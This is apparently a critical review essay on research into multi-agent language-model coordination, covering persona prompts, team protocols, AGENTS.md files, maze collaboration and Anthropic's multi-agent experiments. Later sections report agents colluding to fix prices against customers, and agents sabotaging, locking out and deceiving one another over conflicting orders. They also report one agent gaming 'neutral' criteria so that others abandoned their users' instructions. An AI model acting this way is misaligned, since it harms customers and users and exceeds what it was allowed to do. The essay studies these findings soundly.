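| Length | Words or tokens each agent must read | A page of background that only one agent needs |
| Interface ownership | Share of handovers for which one named agent is responsible and has the whole rule | Who decides the format in which prices reach the invoice code? |

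A team's instructions can be complete and still leave no agent responsible for an interface, as with the divided rounding rule in the eight-step invoice chain. The measures can also conflict, because adding a missing rule makes the instructions more complete but also longer.

Structure covers roles, hierarchy and protocol (the rule that sets when each agent acts and what it sees of the others' work). A practical way to tell structure from instructions is that an agent can ignore an instruction but not structure. For example, a prompt that tells an agent it is in charge is an instruction, while software that lets the others start only when that agent assigns them work is structure. Roles fall in between because they usually reach agents as text, so rewriting role specifications, as Cemri and colleagues did in ChatDev, can change both instructions and structure.

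### Ten agents guess a number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025; ICLR 2026), Riedl tested how instructions affect group behaviour in a game where agents couldn't message each other. Ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They couldn't see each other's guesses and didn't know how many agents were playing.

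On a summary page, Riedl gives the example of ten agents whose guesses must add up to 55. If every agent guesses 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If they all respond by guessing 6, the total is 60, which is too high, and the group can go back and forth indefinitely. To reach 55, the agents have to make different guesses. For example, five could guess 5 while the other five guess 6.

Riedl ran 600 groups under three sets of instructions:

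- **Plain.** The prompt explained the game and recommended binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the range that remains. This is good advice for one player but poor advice for ten, because agents with the same range will choose the same midpoint.
- **Personas.** Each agent also received a short character description, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
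- **Personas and other agents.** The prompt also told agents, as a secondary approach, to think about what others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

Riedl calls the last of these the theory-of-mind condition, after the psychological term for reasoning about what others think. Every group that received this instruction also had personas, so the experiment cannot isolate the instruction's effect.

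### Synergy between agents that never communicate

Without messages to examine, Riedl looked for coordination in the guesses, using synergy, a concept from information theory. Synergy is information that several sources provide together but not separately. The standard example is exclusive-or, a rule that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match.

| First bit | Second bit | Target |
|---|---|---|
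| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all four rows are equally likely, someone who knows only one of the two bits still has a 50% chance of guessing the target, but someone who knows both can work it out exactly. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here, I with the target is 0 bits for each source alone and 1 bit for the two together.

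Partial information decomposition divides the information that sources A and B provide about a target T into four parts:

I(A, B; T) = unique to A + unique to B + redundancy + synergy.

For exclusive-or, this gives 1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1. If A and B were both copies of the target, each alone would provide the whole bit, giving 1 = 0 + 0 + 1 + 0.

Riedl applied this to the game by treating the next round as the outcome to predict. Time-delayed mutual information measures how much a system's state in one round reveals about its state in a later one. Before calculating it, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target number from each guess. With a target of 55 and ten agents, the equal share is 5.5, so a guess of 6 becomes +0.5. For the main analysis, Riedl then sorted these values into two levels, low and high.

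One measure, called emergence capacity, is the synergy between two agents' current guesses when the target is their next pair of guesses. The group's score is the median over all 45 pairs. Another, the practical criterion, uses the group's error V, which is its total minus the target:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(agent k's guess now; V next).

S is positive if the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each agent's contribution gives separately. Another measure calculates how much the guesses of three agents at a time jointly reveal about the group's next error. Riedl interprets a high value as a sign that the agents' behaviour is closely tied to the shared goal.

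Agents can score well on these measures without coordinating, because they all react to the same feedback and their guesses tend to move together. Short games also produce estimates that are too high. Riedl therefore compared the real scores with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which kept the total but removed any stable roles. Another rearranged blocks of rounds to break longer-term connections. As a stricter control, Riedl removed the pattern that simulated agents produce when they follow binary search mechanically. Groups of these simulated agents solve the game only when the target divides evenly among them.

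### What the extra instruction changed

All three conditions produced more synergy than the shuffled data. Agents with personas differed from each other more consistently than agents without them, and the instruction to consider others increased these differences further. That instruction also raised the three-agent measure above its level in the other two conditions (p < 0.001). This is good evidence that the wording changed how the groups played.

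The synergy results are less clear. Emergence capacity was significant in 37% of plain groups, 44% of groups with personas and only 18% of groups with personas that were also told to consider others. Riedl's summary page describes both synergy criteria as significantly higher in this last condition, but these percentages do not support that.

The choice of control can reverse the result. The table shows p-values for emergence capacity when Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two. A low value is evidence of synergy.

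| Pattern removed from the data | Plain | Personas | Personas and other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend over time | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Mechanical binary search | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl gives more weight to the second row because it removes the pattern the game itself creates. This is reasonable, but a finding that depends so heavily on the control needs confirmation in another task.

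Success rates were similar in all three conditions, so the instruction to consider others did not clearly help groups win. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, although groups with more of both tended to do better (p = 0.014). Riedl estimated that the instruction raised success by about 3 percentage points through its effect on synergy, but the 95% interval ran from roughly zero to 7.

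Success also did not depend detectably on which of the 20 available personas a group received or on how diverse they were. In 7,150 preliminary games with 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50%, probably because randomness also stops agents from making identical guesses.

### Speaking order and self-chosen roles

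The guessing game kept the structure fixed and changed the instructions. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) instead changed the protocol for agents working on invented business and technical tasks, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. Quality scores could range from 0.25 to 1.

| Protocol | How the agents work | 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
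|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, then the others work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Agents act in a fixed order, read all earlier work on the task, and choose a role or sit out | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | Agents announce their intended roles, then make final decisions | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | Agents decide simultaneously, seeing only which roles agents took in past tasks | 0.503 | – |

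Dochkina's main claims are that the sequential protocol beats full autonomy by 44% and central control by 14%. The 44% comes from the smaller experiment (0.724 / 0.503 = 1.44) and the 14% from the larger one (0.875 / 0.767 = 1.14). The sequential protocol also beat central control with two other models, by 12.4% with DeepSeek v3.2 and 12.2% with GLM-5. Dochkina tested four more protocols inspired by biology but left their detailed results for a later paper.

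A language model rated each solution from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and the quality score is the total divided by 16. GPT-4o was the judge in the first two series of experiments and GPT-5.4 in the third. No person graded the work, and there were no tests with known answers. Dochkina acknowledges that language-model judges may favour longer answers and plans to have people check a sample.

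The scale also makes the percentages hard to interpret, because even the worst possible solution receives 4 of the 16 points. The 44% gap is between averages of about 11.6 and 8.0 points. Subtracting the minimum 4 points from each average raises the gap to 87%. The differences are clearer in points. The sequential protocol scored about 3.5 points higher than full autonomy and 1.7 points higher than a coordinator, on a scale that runs from 4 to 16.

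Several of the paper's statistics are inconsistent or misleading:

- Dochkina writes that the choice of protocol "explains 44% of quality variation". The figure is a ratio of two averages, which says nothing about the share of variation explained.
- The corresponding figure for the choice of model is about 14%, based on Claude and GLM-5 under the same protocol. Their sequential scores, 0.875 and 0.800, differ by only 9%. In another experiment in the same paper, the best model scored 174% higher than the worst.
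- The difference between the simplest and hardest tasks has an effect size (the gap divided by the standard deviation) of 22.9, which is implausibly large. The hardest tasks averaged 0.614 with a standard deviation of 0.020. But single scores move in steps of 0.0625, so even if every run received one of the two scores nearest the average, the standard deviation would be 0.024. The published figure probably describes averages of several runs, which vary less than single runs do.
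- The abstract describes 25,000 tasks, but the table of experiments adds up to 20,810.

The sequential protocol's advantage was consistent across three models and may still be real, but the paper gives no sound basis for concluding that protocol matters more than model choice.

The results for large teams are also weaker than they appear. Quality did not differ detectably between teams of 64 and 256 agents (p = 0.61), but those teams worked on the simplest tasks, where average quality was at least 0.958 at every team size, leaving little room for improvement. About 45% of the agents in the largest teams did not participate. The published comparisons between protocols involved only 8 or 16 agents.

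The experiments also don't show why the sequential protocol did better. Its agents could choose their roles, but they could also read their predecessors' finished work, which agents under the shared protocol could not. To separate the two explanations, Dochkina would also have had to test a fixed order with assigned roles.

### Changing the structure without changing the information

Ao and colleagues (2026) argue that a planner with access to more information than a single agent may do better because of the information rather than the team structure. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov followed this argument and designed a study to avoid the problem.

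The teams forecast 100 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on the outcomes of future events. All the outcomes became known after the training cutoff of Claude Opus 4.6, the model every team used. The teams also had the same tools, prompt template and limit on the length of each response, and web search was off. Total computation could vary because some structures require more of it.

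Nechepurenko and Shuvalov scored forecasts with the Brier score, the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.09, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

| Structure | How it works | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | One agent researches, the next analyses and the last forecasts | 0.153 | $0.36 |
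| Independent ensemble | Three agents forecast separately and software combines their answers | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | A planner divides the question among specialists and combines their work | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | Agents read each other's forecasts and revise them | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | Agents revise until they nearly agree or reach a limit of three rounds | 0.181 | $0.10 |

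The market's prices scored 0.152, so none of the teams beat the market. No two structures differed significantly, and the smallest p-value among the ten comparisons was 0.075 before correction. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming the consensus team's disadvantage would take up to about 500 questions, and that most of the other comparisons would take between 1,100 and 2,500. The ensemble and the orchestrator scored so similarly on the questions they both completed that confirming a difference would take more than a million questions.

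In this setup, the orchestrator cost three times as much as the ensemble but did not forecast any better. The extra cost came mainly from agents rereading the question, tool results and earlier work. Software that stores repeated text more efficiently might reduce it.

The consensus result is also interesting because the researchers had predicted it. The Brier score can be split into three parts:

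Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error is the gap between stated probabilities and how often events actually happened, and resolution measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not. For the consensus team, uncertainty (0.249) plus calibration error (0.026) minus resolution (0.094) equals 0.181. Its resolution was the lowest of the five, as expected if pressure to agree removes useful differences of opinion. Some of the paper's other predictions did less well. The abstract counts three of five as upheld, but the detailed results describe two as upheld, two as partly upheld and one, for the orchestrator, as wrong.

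The pipeline ranked first here, as the sequential protocol did in Dochkina's study, but its agents were assigned roles instead of choosing them. If the pattern holds in larger samples, reading finished work may matter more than choosing a role. Extra computation could also explain the result, since the pipeline used 3.6 times as many tokens as the ensemble.

### Standing instruction files for coding agents

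Developers often give coding agents a standing instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that contains a project overview, build and test commands, and style rules. More than 60,000 open-source projects have one. The controlled experiments on these files involve single agents, but they measure the effect of instructions more directly than most studies of teams.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, compared how agents performed with no instruction file, with one the agent wrote using its recommended setup command, and with one written by the project's developers. They used 300 tasks from well-known Python projects without developer-written files, and built a new set of 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects that had them. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task once in each available condition.

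Machine-written files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, but either change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.87 and 0.37). Developer-written files raised it by 2.4%, which could also be due to chance (p = 0.21). Developer-written files did better than machine-written ones in a direct comparison (p = 0.038), but the difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the researchers' four comparisons.

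The effect on cost was more consistent. These are the average costs per task on the new set:

| Model | No file | Machine-written | Developer-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

On average across the models, machine-written files raised the cost by 23% and developer-written files by about 19%. Agents followed the instructions in the files, which led them to explore and test more, but this extra work didn't solve noticeably more tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out machine-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that agents would not find in the project's ordinary documentation.

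The revised paper by Gloaguen and colleagues finds no significant effect of instruction files on success, so it does not show that the files do harm. An earlier version of the abstract warned that unnecessary requirements can make tasks harder, and *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) cites the study as finding that files generally reduce success. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories* also points out that comparing whole files cannot show which kinds of instruction raise the cost. A useful test command and a redundant overview in the same file may have opposite effects.

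*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) compared the same tasks with and without a file and found that agents finished sooner and wrote fewer tokens with one. This may conflict less than it seems to with the results of Gloaguen and colleagues, who counted total cost, including reading. An agent could write less and still cost more if it rereads a long file at every step. But they also found that agents took more steps, which suggests that the tasks or the files differed too.

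Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to resolve the disagreement with 288 scored runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code and Codex worked without a context file, with the whole file in the prompt, or with reference pages they could open when needed. For two of the three projects, the reference pages were 10 and 18 times as long as the original file.

| Agent | No file | Whole file | Pages on demand |
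|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Khatri estimates that any effect is smaller than 10 percentage points for Claude and 15 for Codex, but these limits deserve little confidence because the study had only a 57% chance of detecting a true effect of 30 points.

Khatri's reading of the near misses helps explain why more information might not raise success. In one near miss, the task called for refreshing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. The agent had chosen the wrong design, and no fact in the file would have corrected that choice.

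A file can still save time if it contains information that would take an agent a long time to discover. One project's file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran all the tests an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average time per attempt fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This result comes from only a few tasks, and Khatri identified it only after looking at the data, but the explanation is simple and easy to test elsewhere.

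### Which effects survive a change of model

Changes in behaviour have carried over between models better than changes in success. Riedl repeated the guessing game with four other models and found that the share of groups with distinct individual behaviour was higher with personas than without them in all four. Adding the instruction to consider others raised this share further in three of the four. Success followed a different pattern:

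| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas seem to have helped Gemini (p ≈ 0.02) and Qwen3 (p ≈ 0.004), if each comparison is taken separately. Adding the instruction to consider others had no clear benefit for any model, and three of the four did worse with it than with personas alone.

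Riedl reports that the smallest model did significantly worse with this instruction than with the plain prompt (p = 0.007), which would mean an instruction intended to improve coordination harmed a weaker model. The evidence for this is weak. Percentages ending in .5 imply at least 200 groups per condition, and with 200, the fall from 10.5% with the plain prompt to 5.5% with the instruction gives a p-value of about 0.10. The published value matches the comparison between 14% with personas and 5.5% with the instruction, so the instruction may have removed a benefit of personas.

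Qwen3 agents had a different problem with the same instructions. They often reasoned in circles when the feedback seemed contradictory, for example when 8 had been too low and 9 too high, and did not recognise that the other agents' guesses had changed as well. Riedl added a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once, which made the runs more reliable. A prompt that works for one model can therefore leave out something another needs.

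The benefit of self-chosen roles also depends on the model. In a separate comparison with eight agents, Dochkina found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher when agents chose their own roles, while GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower. Dochkina concludes that only models above a certain level of ability benefit from choosing roles. Two models are too few to establish that threshold, and the same paper counts GLM-5 among the strong models when it compares the sequential protocol with a coordinator. The advantage of having agents work in a fixed order and see earlier work is better supported, because all three models showed it, but its size still depends on one language model's judgement.

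Khatri suggests that earlier studies of instruction files disagreed because different agents find different tasks difficult. Claude solved one task in all nine attempts, while Codex solved it in six. On another, Claude succeeded four times and Codex never did. An instruction file is unlikely to change the result on a task that an agent always or never solves. On 6 of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, only one agent had mixed results. This may explain part of the disagreement, but Khatri mistakenly says the study by Gloaguen and colleagues tested only Claude agents, when it also tested Codex and Qwen Code. Developers testing new instructions should still choose tasks that their agent solves only some of the time, and should choose them again after changing the model.

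## Agents that must deal with each other as peers

In most of the experiments described so far, a developer chose the team's structure and its members shared one goal. Agents that work for different users or companies may have neither advantage. They have to find a common way of describing the task, decide what to believe and settle conflicts as they go. A maze study and a series of experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026 test how well agents do this.

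### One maze, two half-maps

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the same 6 × 6 maze but hid about half the squares on each agent's map. Together, the two maps showed every square. The agents had to agree on each move before making it, but nobody told them how to describe the maze to each other. Another model then read the conversation and extracted the route.

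Mazes are useful here because an agent can also solve them alone. The researchers tested 32 models in three ways: alone with the full map, alone with both half-maps, and in conversation with a copy of themselves. The second test is an important control because the agent must combine two maps but doesn't have to communicate. Half the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse with two half-maps. Nearly all of them did worse with a partner.

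The main score measures progress:

progress = (a − b) / a,

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go when the agents stop or make an invalid move. If the shortest route has eight steps and they stop three short, they score 0.625. These are some of the results for pairs of identical agents:

| Model | Progress | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
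| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

Some pairs failed because they used the same notation differently. In one conversation, two Grok 3 agents gave positions as pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other the column. The start and the goal were at (1, 1) and (5, 5), which are the same in either order, so neither agent noticed the difference. One of them then accepted that a square was a wall, even though its own map showed the square as open.

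Stronger models often prevented this in their opening message. In one example, o3 listed every square on its map, explained how it numbered them and asked for the missing ones. GPT-4.1 mini suggested only that the agents compare the squares near the start.

The opening also affected mixed pairs. When o3 started a conversation with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 and solved 52% of the mazes. When GPT-4.1 mini started, they scored 0.62 and solved 31%, apparently because o3 copied its partner's looser style. One opening message from o3 substantially improved the score, even when a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini then took over. Bringing o3 in later helped less, so a developer who can use a strong model only briefly should probably use it at the start.

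The gap clearly exists for most of these models, but its size is uncertain. Only agents working alone had a separate chance to review their solution. The instructions also told everyone to hurry, which may have discouraged pairs from comparing maps first. Conversations were also harder to grade. When two other models regraded a sample, at least one disputed 29% of the successful paired runs, compared with 9% of the successful solo runs. Davidson and colleagues found that regrading barely changed the averages, but that GPT-5's few failures were grading errors caused by an unfamiliar notation. GPT-5 therefore had practically no gap on these mazes.

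The problem persists in newer models, at least small ones. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, found that GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% of similar mazes when working alone with the full map, but almost none when two agents communicated freely. Their test differed somewhat in that agents exchanged messages for up to four rounds and the last speaker chose the move.

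Shi and colleagues then had agents send only the probability that each move was correct. These probabilities help a partner only if they are well calibrated. Correcting them with data from other mazes at least doubled the success rate for all four models tested. But for GPT-5.4 nano, a crude rule worked about as well. Whenever the agent favoured going up or left, the rule replaced its answer with equal probabilities for down and right. The goal was always at the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Much of that model's gain therefore came from information about the mazes rather than better communication.

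*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports failures in even simpler settings, where leading models reasoned poorly about what an unfamiliar partner would do.

### Searching for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) begins with a task that is easy to split among agents. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were new and valid. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

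With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. This comparison is misleading because the coordinating agents used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere. The independent agents had to concentrate on each project's core directories, and only about half of the 266 flaws were in those directories.

| Search | Flaws | Tokens | Flaws per million tokens |
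|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |
| Coordinating agents, all code | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Coordinating agents, core directories only | about 133 | 27 million | 4.9 |

The apparent advantage falls from nearly thirteen times as many flaws to about 1.5 times as many when counted per token. The remaining difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08, if each flaw counts as an independent find), and Anthropic describes the two rates as comparable.

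The calculation is also somewhat unfair to the coordinating agents, because it counts all their tokens but only half their findings. If they spent half their tokens outside the core directories, their rate inside was still about 9.9. But the coordinating agents also had an advantage, because they could choose the most promising places to look. A fair test would let independent agents search all the code with the same 27 million tokens.

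Of the 21 flaws the independent agents found, 12 were also found by the other method, so the independent search would have added only nine to the other method's 266. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary because they had only those 12 flaws in common. The choice of model may matter more than the method, since a coordinating group running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws, although it may have used a different number of tokens.

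Anthropic predicts that coordination will eventually beat independent search, because agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Sharing discoveries can help. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reproduces Anthropic's chart alongside evidence that agents in a real attack used methods their peers had posted.

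### Up to 80 agents building one game

Agents looking for flaws hardly depend on each other, since one agent missing a flaw doesn't spoil another's work. To test a more demanding case, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository.

Anthropic tried three sets of instructions. One told the agents to form teams, another specified the types of team, and the third named one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of instructions had little effect. Destefanis and Aste found the same when they named a coordinator only in the prompt, although Anthropic also told the other agents to obey.

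All the games were bad. They were hard to understand and ran at the wrong speed for people. Success couldn't distinguish the groups, so Anthropic compared two process measures instead.

The first measure was the share of pull requests that the group merged. A pull request is a proposal to add one agent's changes to the shared program, and merging accepts it. The other measure, code sharing, shows how much an agent works on files that others also write. If an agent wrote a share w of each file, its score is

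code sharing = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w.

An agent that wrote all of one file and 20% of another scores (0 + 0.16) / 1.2 = 0.13, while an agent that wrote 20% of each file scores 0.8. Anthropic reports the median agent's score for each group.

The models differed greatly on these measures:

- **Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6**, the oldest models, worked on the same files but often produced conflicting changes and abandoned them. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests and merged few. The share they merged fell steeply as groups grew.
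- **Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview** merged most of their pull requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files.
- **Sonnet 5**, the newest model in this test, merged most of its pull requests while sharing relatively more code.

Anthropic treats agents working only in their own files as avoiding coordination. In Malone and Crowston's terms, this leaves the agents fewer dependencies to manage, which is often good engineering. It becomes a problem if nobody makes the separate parts work together. The scores can't show whether anyone did this, and Sonnet 5 scored better without producing a good game.

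### Copies that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". All the agents had the same model and instructions, and nothing yet distinguished their situations. The name would have been a reasonable choice if only one agent had used it. Groups in Riedl's guessing game had the same difficulty.

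Other groups behaved similarly. When Anthropic asked agents to each make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that could compile itself. Although they could have discussed their plans, agents with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other, agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time.

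Shared habits make failures more sudden even if they don't make them more common. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10% chance of making a certain mistake. If they act independently, about three will make it in a typical run, and ten or more almost never will. If they always act alike, nobody makes the mistake in nine runs out of ten, and all 30 make it in the tenth. (The same correlation means that 30 copies provide less evidence than 30 independent cases.)

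Anthropic saw something similar when agents had to share a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents checked for openings as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

Anthropic selected these examples and gives no rate for most of them. It argues that people would vary more, which is likely, but reports no comparison with people on the same tasks. Some of the uniformity should be easy to reduce. For example, if agents start at different times, later ones can see which names are taken. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different models.

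### Sellers that agree on a price

Similar agents can also cooperate easily against a third party. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product set their prices and customers prefer the cheapest. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and was told to maximise its own profit. Competition should push prices down towards the wholesale price, because each seller can win customers by slightly undercutting the others.

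When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic reports that the agents kept colluding after it removed all direct communication, by matching each other's publicly listed prices to the penny.

The result with a private channel is convincing because the agents stated their agreement. Matching prices are weaker evidence, since sellers would also charge the same price under perfect competition. To establish that the agents colluded without communicating, Anthropic would need to show that prices stayed well above cost, but its account does not give the price levels.

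Tests by Andon Labs, which runs agents in simulated businesses, support the broader finding. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). In a separate simulation, Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only model to propose collusion to the others.

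*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than the models before it, so the tendency has not grown with every release. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 joined or proposed price agreements but also broke 11 truces across its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi.

### Deciding whom to believe

Agents that depend on each other for information need to recognise bad information without ignoring good information. Anthropic tested these abilities separately.

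In the first test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally did better.

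The other test used a hidden profile, a type of problem that psychologists developed to study human groups. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, Ana and Ben. All four know the same minor facts in favour of Ana. Each also knows one important fact in favour of Ben that nobody else knows. Taken together, the facts favour Ben. The group will choose correctly only if its members mention what they alone know and take each other's information seriously.

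Anthropic ran 400 such discussions with each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of them, while groups using the other models did so in only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the groups didn't fail because the reasoning was too hard. If four agents had voted by tossing coins, at least three would have chosen the better option 31% of the time. Most discussions therefore did little to overcome the misleading evidence, and groups using some of the models did worse than random voting.

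Anthropic points out that the two tests require opposite corrections. An agent that becomes more suspicious will catch more lies but may dismiss the one agent that has a decisive fact. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so it can't simply have been more trusting or more suspicious than the other models. It must have been better at judging when to trust or at sharing what it knew.

Anthropic describes performance on the hidden profile as increasing with a model's intelligence. The published scores look more like a jump, since one model reached 85% and none of the others exceeded 36%. Anthropic also doesn't separate discussions in which an agent never mentioned its fact from those in which the others ignored it. Developers could fix the first problem, but not the second, by requiring every agent to list what it knows before discussion.

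### Three agents with incompatible orders

In one experiment, Anthropic gave agents goals that they could not all achieve. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. The copies had four hours and did not initially know about each other. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, using a set-up based on behaviour it had seen in real use.

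All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out, disrupted each other's work and disguised their own programs, and their methods sometimes grew more aggressive. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program look like a rival's so that the rival would leave it alone.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups. An episode ended by force if one agent shut out the others, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Episodes that never ended were unsettled. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Those with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly ended within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce. With 120 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for the 98% figure is about 94% to nearly 100%.

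The figure describes only how the conflict ended. In some episodes, a Mythos agent locked the others out before reversing this and negotiating. A company whose system was unusable for an hour would not regard that as a peaceful outcome. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action faster.

A truce also doesn't mean that the agents served their users well. At most one user could get the language they wanted, so the best response was to stop and ask a person which instruction to follow. Many agents that reached a truce did this, after removing their harmful code and apologising. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a speed contest between the languages. The agent using Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral while favouring Rust, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still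 Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, raises this problem.

The experiment can't show how often such conflicts happen in practice, because Anthropic chose the contradictory orders and gave the agents enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out. A company could prevent much of the damage with ordinary precautions, such as giving each agent its own copy of the program and letting only a person control user accounts.

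### Does coordination come with capability?

Anthropic concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence", or from making individual agents better behaved. There is good evidence that a model's solo performance is a poor guide to how it works with others. Nearly every model could solve the hidden-profile task alone, but most failed in groups. In the maze study, when each model was paired with a copy of itself, Grok 3 scored far lower than the smaller Grok 3 mini. In the game experiment, Sonnet 5 combined merging with shared work better than Mythos Preview, although Anthropic treats the Mythos models as a more capable class.

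But Anthropic's own results are consistent with coordination improving as models get better. Mythos 5 did far better than earlier models on the hidden profile and nearly always reached a truce. Newer models were also better at noticing lies, and GPT-5 had almost no gap on the mazes. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models and those that reason before answering tended to collaborate better, with some exceptions. I think capability most likely helps coordination but does not guarantee it.

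Comparing generations cannot show why the newer models improved, because they differ from older ones in both training and general ability. Some may have had more practice working with other agents. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare models that score similarly when working alone but were trained differently.

There are also reasons to treat the improvement itself with some caution. Anthropic designed the tests, ran them on its own models and published the results in a post with less detail than a research paper normally provides. It does not report how many groups it ran in each setting of the game experiment, so readers can't judge how much the merge and sharing scores vary by chance. Anthropic openly reports its newest models' failures, which makes deliberate flattery unlikely, but other researchers still need to repeat the tests.

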